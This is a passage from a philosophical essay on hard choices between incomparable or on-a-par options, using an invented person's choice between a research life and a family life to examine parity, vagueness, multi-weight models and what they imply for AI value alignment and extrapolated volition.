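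The steps must also not introduce a new value. If a lawyer's salary rises little by little from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the lawyer becomes rich, and that may matter in its own right. Chang replies that she needs only one sequence of steps without this problem. She can also improve one option while making the other worse, until they are clearly comparable.

A more serious objection is that the argument looks like a sorites, a type of puzzle that exploits vague words. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares it with the argument that a person with a million pounds is not rich, because a person with £1 is not rich and one more pound never makes anyone rich. Chang anticipated this objection and pointed out that an argument can proceed by small steps and still be sound, as when one shows that every number reached by repeatedly adding 1 to 0 is a natural number. She also argued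 that "comparable" does not seem to come in degrees, and that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative".

Elson replies that Chang looked for vagueness in only one place. Perhaps Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, but there is no sharp line between the sculptors who are comparable with Mozart and those who are not. Premise 4 would then seem just as compelling as "one more pound never makes anyone rich", and for the same bad reason. If there is a sharp line, one small change does destroy comparability, and premise 4 is false. Chang would first have to convince her opponents that no such line exists, after which the rest of the argument would add nothing against them.

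Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also suspects that premise 4 begs the question, and adds that it leaves very little room for incomparability. Almost anything has a version bad enough to be clearly worse than its rival, so anyone who accepts the premise has nearly ruled out incomparability before looking at any cases.

Elson says he hasn't shown that parity is impossible, or even that the chaining argument is definitely a sorites. Everyone agrees that a millionaire is rich, so the argument about pounds must go wrong somewhere, but nobody can take for granted that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Still, someone who already believes in incomparability has no reason to change their mind. Ines learns from the miserable research life that a life of research and a life of family can be comparable, but not whether the two lives she is choosing between are.

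Chang had presented parity as a way to bring hard choices back within the reach of reason. In 2009 Martijn Boot, another of her critics, argued that parity gives no more guidance than incomparability does. If Ines learns that her two lives are on a par, she knows how they compare, but she has no more reason to live one than the other. In 2002 Chang herself wrote that it "remains to be seen" how anyone can justify a choice between things on a par, and claimed only that parity does not rule out a justification. She later answered that a person can create a new reason by committing to one option. Boot's point therefore holds for parity on its own, and a helper who found that Ines's lives were on a par could not tell her that either was better.

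### Vagueness

Nicolas Espinoza objected in 2008 that the small improvement argument cannot tell incomparability from vagueness. Its first premise is that neither option is better. If "better" is vague here, that premise isn't true, because the claim that the research life is better is not false, only not definitely true. Someone in that situation would still naturally deny that either life is better, and adding a technician might not change their answer. Andersson and Herlitz report that other philosophers have concluded that nobody should add new relations to the familiar three while vagueness may explain the same judgments.

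John Broome has defended vagueness as the explanation since the 1990s, and he restates the case in Andersson and Herlitz's collection. He starts by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colors that runs from pure red to bluish purple. Colors near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and colors near the purple end are definitely not. Those in between are borderline because "redder" is vague.

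Broome analyzes vagueness using sharpenings, the precise meanings that a vague word could take without misuse. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. For Ines, a sharpening might be an exact weighting of closeness, discovery and the other items on her list. On some weightings the research life is better, and on others the family life is. It would then be definitely true that one life is better or that they are exactly equal, because that is true on every sharpening. But neither life would be definitely better.

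Those who believe in parity and those who believe in incomparability both need something more, a zone in which definitely neither option is better and they are definitely not equal. Broome originally tried to rule out such a zone with his collapsing principle. Applied to Ines, it holds that if it is definitely false that the family life is better, but not definitely false that the research life is better, then the research life is definitely better. The idea is that the research life has an advantage because only the family life's claim to be better has definitely failed.

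Suppose the research life improves slowly until it leaves the zone at the top. Because "better" is vague, the zone should have a blurred upper edge. For any version of the research life on that edge, it is definitely false that the family life is better, but not definitely false that the research life is better. By the collapsing principle, that version is definitely better, so it is not on a blurred edge after all. The zone therefore cannot exist if "better" is vague, and Broome takes it as obvious that "better" is vague.

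Elson found a counterexample to the collapsing principle. He prefers to spend his holidays in large countries, but has no preference between two large ones or between two that are not large. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. It is definitely false that Ireland is a better destination for him than France, but it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

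Broome now accepts this. Johan Gustafsson, writing in 2018, disputed Elson's counterexample but offered one of his own, which Broome considers less watertight but still effective. Broome continues to find the collapsing principle attractive for ordinary cases and treats it as some evidence for vagueness. (Elson, despite refuting the principle, agrees with him that vagueness is the right explanation.)

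### Two choices that leave Ines worse off

Broome's restatement relies more on a puzzle about choosing twice, which he illustrates with Sartre's student. In Ines's version, the university offers her the research post with a technician, and she turns it down to live near her father. A week later the technician has left, but nothing else has changed. The university offers her the post without a technician, and she accepts. She ends up with the worse version of the post when she could have had the better one.

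If her two lives are incomparable or on a par, each decision was permissible when she made it, since she never took an option that was worse than the alternative. Broome looks for some other fault. Perhaps she dropped her intention to stay without thinking about it, but she could also have thought about it and changed her mind. A commitment to her father might have made staying the better option, but she might not have made one. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz would say that her preferences must not run in a circle, from the better post to her father, from her father to the worse post, and from there back to the better post. Broome replies that a common argument against circular preferences is that they lead to bad outcomes like hers. He concludes that she may have done nothing wrong unless someone can explain, independently of those outcomes, why her preferences must not be circular.

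If the options are instead vaguely ranked, Ines made at least one wrong choice on every sharpening, because either the post with a technician is better than the family life or the family life is better than the post without one. There may be no answer as to which choice was wrong. Vagueness also allows for degrees. The post with a technician is better than the family life on more sharpenings than the post without one is, so Ines had more reason to hesitate the second time. Broome thinks both results match what people would naturally say about such a case, and that a zone of incomparability or parity does not by itself allow for such degrees.

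The strength of this argument depends on whether Ines must have made a mistake. She has lost a technician, but changing your mind can leave you worse off without being a mistake. Broome himself thinks she could sensibly take the second offer to undo a first choice she regrets. A defender of parity can account for degrees too, by saying that the better post needs fewer further improvements to overtake the family life. Broome allows that other explanations of this kind are possible, though they require extra assumptions.

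### Chang's reply to the vagueness view

Chang's main reply is that people can settle a vague case by decree, but not a hard one. Suppose Jack must sort everything into two piles, "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack knows exactly how many hairs Herbert has and where they are, and nothing important depends on the sorting, so Jack can toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree, because neither pile was wrong.

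Now Jack must decide whether Mozart goes in the pile for "more creative than Michelangelo". If he says yes and Jill says no, they can argue about it, and flipping a coin would not settle the disagreement. Chang says such cases have "resolutional remainder", meaning that the question is still open after someone has stipulated an answer. If Ines stipulated that discovery counts for 60% of a good life, she could still ask whether it should count for that much.

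A defender of vagueness could say that different weightings are just different ways of making a vague word precise, so choosing one is as arbitrary as choosing how many hairs a person can have and still count as bald. Chang answers that people argue about weightings too, and that whether originality matters more than clarity in philosophy is a real question. The defender could also say that value words are always open to argument, even where they are vague. Chang replies that existing accounts of vagueness let people settle borderline cases by stipulation, so her opponents would need a new account.

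In her chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, she extends the reply from vagueness in words to vagueness in the world. It may be indeterminate whether a particular droplet belongs to a cloud, however precisely we speak. She says an arbitrary answer would do even there, whereas in a hard case it would leave the question open.

This is a good reason to doubt that vagueness alone explains Ines's difficulty, but it doesn't favor parity in particular. If one life is better and nobody knows which, a decree would also leave the question open. Ines can't rely on her dislike of tossing a coin either, because it may show only how much is at stake. Chang's test concerns what is true of the two lives when nothing depends on the answer, and that is hard to imagine about one's own future.

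### What would tell the three apart

A helper who knew everything about Ines would not find a winner under any of the three explanations, with one exception. If the lives are incomparable or on a par, it is a fact that neither is better. If the ranking is vague, no claim that names a winner is definitely true. The exception arises if vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, as some philosophers think. Elson notes that this view is compatible with explaining hard cases by vagueness. One of Ines's lives could then be better, but she could not know which.

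Ines can look for vagueness by making her terms precise. Chang accepts that what belongs in a comparison can be vague, such as whether access to natural beauty counts toward the goodness of a career. It may be just as vague whether "always there" requires living in the same town or only answering the phone. If Ines decides that a daily call is enough, and the research life then comes out ahead and she has no further questions, her difficulty was at least partly about what her words meant. If she still wonders whether a daily call really is enough for her father, she faces a question about value that no definition will settle.

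Ines can also notice how she hesitates. Chang observes that people who are willing to call Herbert bald are about as willing to call him not bald. In Chang's appointments example, by contrast, the committee may lean toward "neither is better" without also leaning toward "this one is better". If Ines swings between "the research life is better" and "no, it isn't", that suggests vagueness or ignorance. A steady judgment that neither is better suggests parity or incomparability, though a steady judgment can still be wrong.

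Parity and incomparability are much harder to tell apart. Ines can check whether she balances closeness against discovery, and the example of the miserable research life suggests she does. That removes one reason for calling her lives incomparable, but it doesn't answer Elson. He allows that lives may be comparable at the bottom of the line and incomparable further up, and no improvement Ines could imagine would show where comparability stops, if it does.

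This uncertainty matters less than it seems to a helper who only wants to know which life is better, since neither life is better under either relation. The greater danger is that the helper overlooks all three explanations and ranks the lives by a single set of weights, which would always produce a winner or a tie, even if the facts about Ines supported neither.

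## Modelling ideals that no single set of weights ranks

A helper could compare Ines's two lives using many sets of weights rather than one, and call one life better only if it comes out ahead on all of them. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a model of this kind in 2008 and later developed it with Alan Hájek.

### A worked example

Suppose Ines scores each life for closeness and for discovery, and sets the rest of her list aside. The family life scores 8 for closeness and 3 for discovery. The research life scores 3 for closeness and 8 for discovery. If closeness has weight w and discovery has the remaining weight, 1 − w, a life's overall score is

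w × closeness + (1 − w) × discovery.

Ines thinks giving closeness a weight below 0.4 or above 0.6 would be a mistake, but she can find no fault with any weight in between. The table compares the research life with the family life and three improved versions of the family life.

| Life (closeness, discovery) | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 | Share of permissible weights at which it beats the research life |
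|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research (3, 8) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | |
| Family (8, 3) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 50% |
| Family (8.5, 3) | 5.2 | 5.75 | 6.3 | 62% |
| Family (10, 3) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 92% |
| Family (11, 3) | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 100% |

The research life wins by 6 to 5 at a weight of 0.4, the family life wins by the same score at 0.6, and they tie only at 0.5. Now Ines finds the flat in her father's street, which raises closeness to 8.5. This improves the family life at every weight, but the research life still wins at 0.4, by 6 to 5.2. The small improvement argument starts from these judgments, and Ines can make all of them here without being ignorant of anything.

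An improvement settles the choice only if the family life wins even at 0.4, the weight that favors it least. At that weight its score is 0.4 times its closeness, plus 1.8 for discovery, and this exceeds 6 only when closeness is above 10.5. (The scale has no top mark.)

### Permissible orderings

Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, gets by without numbers. He starts from preference orderings, which rank the options a person is considering and may leave gaps where the person has no preference. An ordering is permissible if someone familiar with the options could have it without making a mistake. In the example, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 produces one permissible ordering. Rabinowicz then defines how two options compare:

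- One is better if every permissible ordering ranks it higher.
- They are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level.
- They are on a par if one permissible ordering ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher.
- They are incomparable if every permissible ordering leaves a gap between them.

The model builds on Franz Brentano's 1889 idea that calling one good better than another means that it is correct to prefer it. In 2004 Joshua Gert allowed for parity by distinguishing preferences that are rationally required from those that are merely permitted.

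By these definitions Ines's lives are on a par. They would be incomparable only if preferring either one were a mistake, which is hard to believe when sensible people prefer each. Rabinowicz isn't sure that ordinary options are ever incomparable in this strict sense. His best candidate is Sophie's Choice, where a mother must choose which of her children to save and any preference seems wrong, though perhaps morally wrong rather than irrational. Raz's two careers, either of which a person may reasonably choose, would probably also be on a par, so part of the dispute between Raz and Chang may be about the word "incomparable".

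Every weight produces a complete ranking, so if these rankings were the only permissible orderings, Ines would be making a mistake by having no preference yet. Rabinowicz's model can avoid this by adding a permissible ordering that leaves the two lives unranked. Ines may then prefer either life, be indifferent between them, or have no preference at all. Rabinowicz counts fifteen ways two options can be related, one for each combination of these four attitudes that might be permissible.

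He also admits that his model has a weakness, because it derives the transitivity of "better than" from the assumption that permissible preferences are transitive, which seems less certain. In *Value relations revisited*, Rabinowicz (2012) conceded that the approach was open to several objections and tried to meet them by reinterpreting preference as favoring one thing more than another, rather than being disposed to choose it.

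### Why a range of scores for each life is not enough

Giving each life its own range of scores and comparing the ranges would be simpler, but it can miss an improvement that holds at every weight. Gert did this with strengths of preference, counting one option as better only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. In the example, the family life ranges from 5 to 6, and with the nearer flat it ranges from 5.2 to 6.3. The ranges overlap, so by Gert's rule the flat doesn't make the family life better, even though it raises that life's score at every weight.

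Comparing the lowest scores with each other and the highest scores with each other fixes that problem but causes another, because a range doesn't show which scores belong to the same weight. The research life also ranges from 5 to 6, so the family life with the nearer flat would rank above it, even though the research life scores higher at a weight of 0.4. The original two lives, with identical ranges, would count as equally good.

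Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, shows that on a few plausible assumptions, this second rule is the only one for ranges that allows parity. She rejects it too, using an example with three juices. Apple, orange and pineapple juice might be on a par in taste, and a mixture of any two might taste better than either ingredient but not better than the third juice. No assignment of ranges allows this for all three mixtures.

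### Almost better

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, add degrees to the model. They call two options incommensurable when permissible orderings disagree about them, but "unranked" is a safer word, since such options may still share a common unit. If nearly all permissible orderings rank one option higher, they call it almost better. Bach and Einstein seem unranked as geniuses. Favoring Einstein over Chopin is a little easier, favoring him over Schumann is easier still, and favoring him over Salieri is no trouble. In the table, the family life with a closeness of 10 ranks higher under 92% of the permissible weights, so Ines might easily mistake it for the better life.

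Broome thought a zone of parity doesn't by itself explain why Ines should hesitate more over some unranked pairs than others. Counting orderings explains this. But Hájek and Rabinowicz grant that Broome could use the same model by treating each ordering as one way of making "better" precise. They prefer their own reading because they think people may reasonably weigh things differently, but they don't claim to have refuted Broome's.

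It can be dangerous to treat "almost better" as "better". Imagine four lives in which Ines sees her family weekly, monthly, once a season and once a year, and does much more research in each than in the one before. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that a person who slowly loses touch with others may at some point become unable to flourish. Suppose there are three permissible orderings of these lives. On all three, there is such a point and no amount of research makes up for crossing it. One ordering puts the point between the first and second lives, another between the second and third, and another between the third and fourth. Two of the three orderings then favor each step, because only one puts the point there. But a helper who followed the majority at each step would lead Ines from the first life to the fourth, which all three orderings rank below the first. With more lives, smaller steps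 and more orderings, the majority for each step can come as close to unanimity as you like.

This can't happen with two scores and a range of weights, because every majority includes the middle weight, 0.5. It can happen when lives contain thresholds, and "always there" sounds like a threshold.

Hájek and Rabinowicz also let some orderings count for more than others, and they acknowledge choosing how much each one counts to fit the value judgments they already accept. Ines can therefore use the model to check whether her judgments are consistent, but she can't use it to find out how the lives compare unless she already knows which weights are permissible.

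### What Chang accepts and rejects

Chang agrees that when two options are on a par, a person may rationally choose either, but she doesn't think parity consists in this. She points out that we can define colors by wavelengths of light, and red is still a color. She separates the question of how two lives compare in value from the question of how a person should respond to them. Rabinowicz explains why the family life isn't better by the fact that Ines may rationally prefer the research life. Chang thinks it is closer to the truth to reverse the explanation and say that Ines may rationally choose the research life because the family life isn't better.

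Chang had proposed a similar model in 2002, using a set of legitimate ways to put numbers on the covering consideration. Rabinowicz objects that if the lives are on a par, it is false that the family life is better, so an evaluation that ranks it higher can't be legitimate. Preferences avoid this problem, since two people can reasonably have opposite preferences even when opposite judgments can't both be true.

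Permissible orderings also can't represent Chang's idea of a difference that has a size but favors neither side. She compared it to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is the same in both directions. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, replies that distance belongs to the pair of cities, and neither has more of it than the other. If the difference is instead one of quality, he thinks it looks more like incomparability. He defines parity using only the word "better". Roughly, two options are on a par if neither is better than the other, but some third option is better than one of them and not the other, and anything better than the third option would be better than both. A family life with a closeness of exactly 10.5 is such a third option. It beats the original family life at every weight and ties with the research life at 0.4, and anything better than it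 would beat the research life at every weight. Carlson's case that options on a par are comparable relies on Chang's chaining argument, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that argument.

Chang also thinks that valuing options on a par properly includes not letting yourself lose out over a series of choices. Swapping between equally good options never leaves you worse off, but swapping between options on a par can. In Broome's puzzle, Ines lost out when she turned down a post with a technician and then accepted it without one. Suppose the technician raises the research life's discovery from 8 to 8.5. Turning down the post with the technician makes sense only at weights above about 0.52, and taking it without the technician makes sense only at 0.5 or below, so no single weight supports both choices. Ines could meet Chang's constraint by keeping to one permissible weight, but the model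 doesn't determine which one.

### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Engineers have two standard ways of building a system that pursues several objectives at once. In Wang's example of the first, a self-driving car's planner combines safety, comfort, progress, lane-centering and energy use into a single weighted score and takes the path that scores best. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives well, and nobody claims that the result is a correct ethical judgment. If a helper did the same for Ines with a weight of 0.55, the family life would win by 5.75 to 5.25. With 0.45, the research life would win by the same margin. Neither result would show that the other weight was just as reasonable.

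The second method lists the Pareto front, the options that no other option beats on one measure while at least matching them on the rest. Wang's example is a study of liver transplants by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of rules for distributing organs. They plotted the rules on the Pareto front for measures such as deaths and regional fairness, and left the choice among those rules to policymakers.

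A Pareto front uses no weights, so it avoids arbitrary ones, but it also can't show how the options on it compare. Both of Ines's lives are on the front whichever weights are permissible. If 0.5 were the only permissible weight, the two lives would be equally good. If the permissible weights ran from 0.55 to 0.7, the family life would be better. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, they are on a par. Even the miserable research life from the chaining argument can be on the front. If that life scores 1 for closeness and 4 for discovery, the family life beats it at every permissible weight, with a narrowest margin of 5 to 2.8. But in a choice between just those two, both are on the front, because the miserable life has slightly more discovery.

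### Wang's Identification Problem

Wang concludes that current AI agents, which rely on these two methods, cannot tell when options are unranked, and calls this the Identification Problem. Measuring how evenly an agent's probabilities are spread over its options doesn't help, because the spread can be just as even when the agent lacks information or when the options are equal.

Wang sees three dangers. If no exact weights are correct, any method of aligning machines with human values that relies on them fails at the outset. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had chosen without difficulty. And an agent that learns from people's choices will misread some of them. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it only after long thought, and the choice looks the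 same in each case.

Wang's proposed solution draws on a remark by Hájek and Rabinowicz that an undecided person is like a jury whose members each have a permissible ordering. The agent would contain an ensemble of reward models, each scoring the options with slightly different weights, and would report a preference only if all the models ranked the options the same way. For Ines, two reward models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would be enough, because the gap between two lives' scores changes at a steady rate as the weight rises, so a life that scores higher at both weights also scores higher at every weight between them. The two models would rank her lives differently, and would still do so after she found the nearer flat.

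Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it. It has some limits that the example makes visible. Two lives can tie at both 0.4 and 0.6 only if their scores are identical, so this ensemble would almost never report that two different lives are equally good. Someone also has to choose the range, and a helper who chose 0.55 to 0.7 would get a unanimous and perhaps mistaken verdict for the family life. Finally, the reward models would disagree in the same way if one weight were correct and the designer merely didn't know which. Wang insists that the ensemble assumes no correct weight, but that assumption is the designer's, and nothing in the output confirms it. (Wang treats the question of how a machine could resolve a hard choice it had identified as a separate problem.)

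### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, had drawn the stronger conclusion from parity that machines cannot resolve hard choices. Machine learning relies on an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so an objective function cannot represent options on a par, which are neither better, worse nor equally good. Goodman also uses this argument against Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people value by watching what they choose. If Alice chooses apple pie over sorbet, Goodman says, we can't infer that she thinks the pie is at least as good.

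Goodman is right that a single objective function can't represent parity. But a set of functions can, as Rabinowicz's orderings do, so the limit applies to one way of representing value and not to mathematics or machines in general. Goodman also claims that only a person can commit to one of the options, but this doesn't follow from how value is represented numerically.

A further problem with Goodman's main example is that definitions of fairness can conflict without being on a par. Designers of a hiring algorithm can define fairness in many ways, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions generally can't all hold at once. Goodman concludes that some definitions are on a par, but one could still matter more than another, just as the family life is better than the miserable research life even though each is better in one respect.

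*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues from Berlin's work that there is no right weighting of human values to discover. It adds that writing a machine's principles in words doesn't help, because the machine must still decide which principle takes priority. This is a good objection to any single set of weights, but it doesn't show that every weighting is acceptable. If some aren't, a helper can still rule out many lives for Ines.

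*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes how preference data for aligning AI is collected. People generally have to pick one of two options and can't answer that they are incomparable, so someone perfectly rational can look irrational. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a single person who has several priorities, each with its own complete ranking. They distinguish conflict, as when a runaway trolley will kill either your mother or a thousand other people, from indifference, as when it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In simulations, forcing an answer where priorities conflicted made the learning program much less accurate on some measures and slightly less on others. When the simulated people could report indecision, the program needed considerably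 fewer questions.

Wang doubts that ordinary people can reliably tell an unranked pair from a tie or from their own uncertainty. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, reports of indecision were useful even without a stated reason, but the simulations do not show that real people would report indecision accurately.

Flanigan and Si also identify a problem that adding answer options doesn't solve. Some priorities, such as not letting harm fall mostly on one group, apply to a whole pattern of decisions, and questions about one case at a time can miss them completely. Ines's ideal of always being there is like this. A helper could ask her about a thousand separate evenings, and she might reasonably choose the laboratory on many of them, without the helper learning that being there every time matters to her.

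### Tests of language models

Wang's argument about optimizers doesn't directly cover large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Wang holds that a model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the part of someone choosing, because it has no holiday to enjoy and no money to save. Whether the model is really choosing seems less important once it acts for someone. If it books Ines's flight, she is just as far from her father either way.

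Wang also reviews studies that treat language models as decision-makers, and finds none showing that the models can recognize unranked options. Economic tests of rationality assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Studies of moral dilemmas record which value the model prioritizes. Research on when a model should use its own discretion looks for conflicts between principles, but these can occur even when one option is plainly better.

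*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It gave models matching and allocation problems in which some preferences were missing or tied. The models often said they were aiming for one property and then selected a solution with another, more often than when preferences were complete and strict. When preferences were missing, they tended to select whichever solution matched the most participants, whatever aim they had stated. When preferences were tied, they often selected a weakly stable matching although a strongly stable one was available. (A matching is weakly stable if no two participants would both gain by leaving their partners for each other. Strong stability also rules out pairs in which one would gain and the other would lose nothing.) So gaps in preferences affect what models choose, but these problems specified the gaps, and the models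 didn't have to discover that two options were unranked.

A small improvement test would involve asking a model to compare Ines's two lives, then adding the technician, then the nearer flat, and checking that the model rates each addition as an improvement to the life it belongs to. The order and wording would also need to vary, because both affect people's answers. Even a perfect result would be hard to interpret, since a model trained on Chang's papers could reproduce the expected answers. That might not matter to a helper, who needs to know whether the choice is hard for Ines rather than for the model. Wang accepts that a model could in principle learn to predict this from human answers, but doubts that anyone could collect enough reliable ones.

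## Extrapolating the person and reading the result

A helper that extrapolates Ines's volition can ask what she would want after Yudkowsky's three upgrades, instead of choosing weights for her. Whether this avoids the problem depends on what each upgrade does to someone with two ideals.

### Knowing more

More knowledge could show Ines that one of her ideals rests on a mistake. Her father might find it humiliating to have a daughter who is always there, and much prefer a weekly letter from the ice. The research life might turn out to be mostly grant applications. She could also be wrong about herself. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice. If Ines learned something like that about either ideal, she might drop it, which would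 end the conflict.

But knowledge can also add options. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) contrasts two effects of better information. It defeats desires that rest on errors, as in Bernard Williams's example of someone who wants to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. It also reveals things that people would want if they had heard of them. Someone who has never come across a kiwi fruit may still have a reason to try one. A well-informed Ines would know of many lives that the real Ines has never considered, and some might attract her as much as the two she is considering.

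If Ines's two lives are on a par, no further fact will rank them. In the example with two scores for each life, she could know every score exactly, and any weight on closeness from 0.4 to 0.6 would still be permissible. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without assuming parity, by considering people who think that facts about the world don't determine what anyone should want for its own sake. If they are right, knowing all the facts wouldn't settle what to want either.

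### Fully informed advisers

Philosophers debated what fully informed selves would want long before anyone proposed building a machine to consult such selves. Railton's account asks what a fully informed person would want their actual self to want. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, explains why the account needs the second "want". Someone going to a film has a reason to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of that person already knows the time, so has no wish to look it up, but would advise the uninformed version to do so. Connie Rosati named such accounts ideal adviser theories in 1995.

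Ines's adviser would have to know what living each life is like, and critics doubt that anyone could know this and still give useful advice. J. David Velleman objected in 1988 that what a person ends up wanting may depend on how the same facts are presented. A chart of her father's tremor and a film of him trying to pour tea might move Ines differently, even if they contained the same information.

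Rosati's objection concerns the adviser's character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, points out that choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves your tastes as they were, whereas someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. According to the objection, you already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully, so an adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a personality that could prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. Ines would then have a more recognizable adviser, but one who understood at least one of the lives less well.

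Rosati also argued that these accounts cannot properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives, and her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. This reply works well for a hot-tempered man who wishes he were calm, since his adviser can take the wish into account. But Ines's adviser would take both her wishes into account and so face the same conflict between them.

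In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the whole approach "unworkable". He argued that you can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave you unable to experience another without bias. So the adviser would have to live one life, forget it, live the other, and then recover both sets of memories. But suddenly remembering a life is different from living it. An adviser who had crossed an ice sheet might remember ten years of Sunday lunches as dull, despite having been happy at the time. Sobel added that the adviser might go mad, or decide that the more limited original person would be better off dead.

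Yudkowsky answered some of this in comments on Muehlhauser and crazy88's post. He denies that the correct judgment of a life is always the one you would make after living it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he does not want his extrapolated volition to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather model how his present values judge possible experiences. This removes the need for amnesia, but Ines's present values are themselves divided.

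The writer gwern replies in *Against utilitarianism* that Sobel's argument assumes an adviser who never errs. An adviser that is allowed some mistakes doesn't have to experience everything. The same post cites a thesis by Anton Tupa, who argues that an adviser can assess a life from knowledge about it, without adopting the outlook of the person living it. People do this when they advise friends, and sometimes do it well. So a helper might still learn something from a well-informed model of Ines, although Sobel's objections make it doubtful that she could compare both lives from one neutral standpoint and say which is better.

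### Thinking for longer

The next upgrade gives Ines more time and a better mind, but she still has to think about one thing before another, and the order may affect what she concludes. Carlsmith describes how people often acquire values in ordinary life. You meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is into cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. An extrapolated person would eventually read every book and meet everyone like Suzy, but might still reach different conclusions depending on which came first.

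In the example with two scores, the family life wins when the weight on closeness is above 0.5, and the research life wins when it is below. Suppose Ines starts at exactly 0.5 and the extrapolation gives her two experiences: a winter looking after her father, which raises the weight, and a season on the ice, which lowers it. Each experience moves the weight by 0.04, or by only 0.02 if she already leans the other way, because people take in more of what they already care about.

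If the winter comes first, her weight rises to 0.54 and then falls to 0.52, so she prefers the family life by 5.6 to 5.4. If the ice comes first, her weight falls to 0.46 and then rises to 0.48, and she prefers the research life by the same margin. Both versions of Ines have had the same experiences and know the same facts. Ten experiences could come in more than 3.6 million different orders.

One could object that giving less weight to unwelcome experiences is a bias that better thinking should remove. If every experience moved Ines by the full 0.04, she would end at 0.5 in either order. But it isn't always clear what counts as bias. Someone who has spent a winter getting to know her father may hear later arguments differently because she now understands something, rather than because she has stopped listening.

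Carlsmith makes the problem harder with the example of an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods and no bad logic. It might brainwash her or show her a more compelling way to live, and after reading it she would say it had done the latter. One could decide whether her extrapolated self should read it by asking whether the same method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content, since a method that can convince you of anything is suspect. Carlsmith points out that love of one's family partly fails this test, because a child brought up by other people would have loved them instead. A helper who applied the test strictly would weaken Ines's attachment to her father and perhaps leave her interest in glaciers alone.

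### Becoming the person she wishes she were

The third upgrade is circular for Ines. To make her more the person she wishes she were, the helper has to know which person that is, and the extrapolation was supposed to determine that. She will probably choose the family life if the helper makes her more patient and more attentive to other people, and research if it makes her better able to concentrate and tolerate solitude. Either way, the helper learns only which qualities it strengthened. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to settle the matter by a vote, using the best procedure.

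In 2004 Yudkowsky specified that the extrapolation should first determine which desires a person wants it to include, and then what the person wants. Fred would presumably leave out his hatred of Steve, but Ines would ask the helper to include both of her ideals.

Asking for more self-control doesn't help either, because it raises Yudkowsky's own question about which parts of a person should control the rest. Suppose Ines is close to solving a problem when her father calls, and she stops work to answer. By her first ideal she has controlled her ambition, but by her second she has let herself be distracted. A helper can't increase her self-control without deciding which description is right.

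Giving the final say to a person's wishes about her own desires would not help Ines, because her conflict is between two ideals. The rule fits a conflict between a desire and an ideal, like that of Carlsmith's Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Even in her case, Carlsmith asks why the second desire should outrank the first when both are just desires.

Yudkowsky noticed that a wish to be better can reduce the spread of an extrapolation. You might be unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if you were a nicer person. Such a wish can also increase the spread, because uncertainty about what kind of person to be may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. A helper could predict most of Ines's ordinary week, in which she works hard and answers most of her calls. But a person who lived fully by her first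 ideal would differ from one who lived fully by her second in where they live, whom they know and what they regret.

The LessWrong post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* describes the same pattern between people. A Marxist and a libertarian may be equally polite to their neighbors, but each one's perfect world would horrify the other. The post concludes that the wish to be better draws on ideals, where people differ most. A commenter replied that a good extrapolation would mostly replace such distant ideals with concrete situations. That could help Ines if she is partly attracted by a vague picture of a heroic explorer. After 200 days in wet boots, she would know whether she still wanted the life once the picture was gone.

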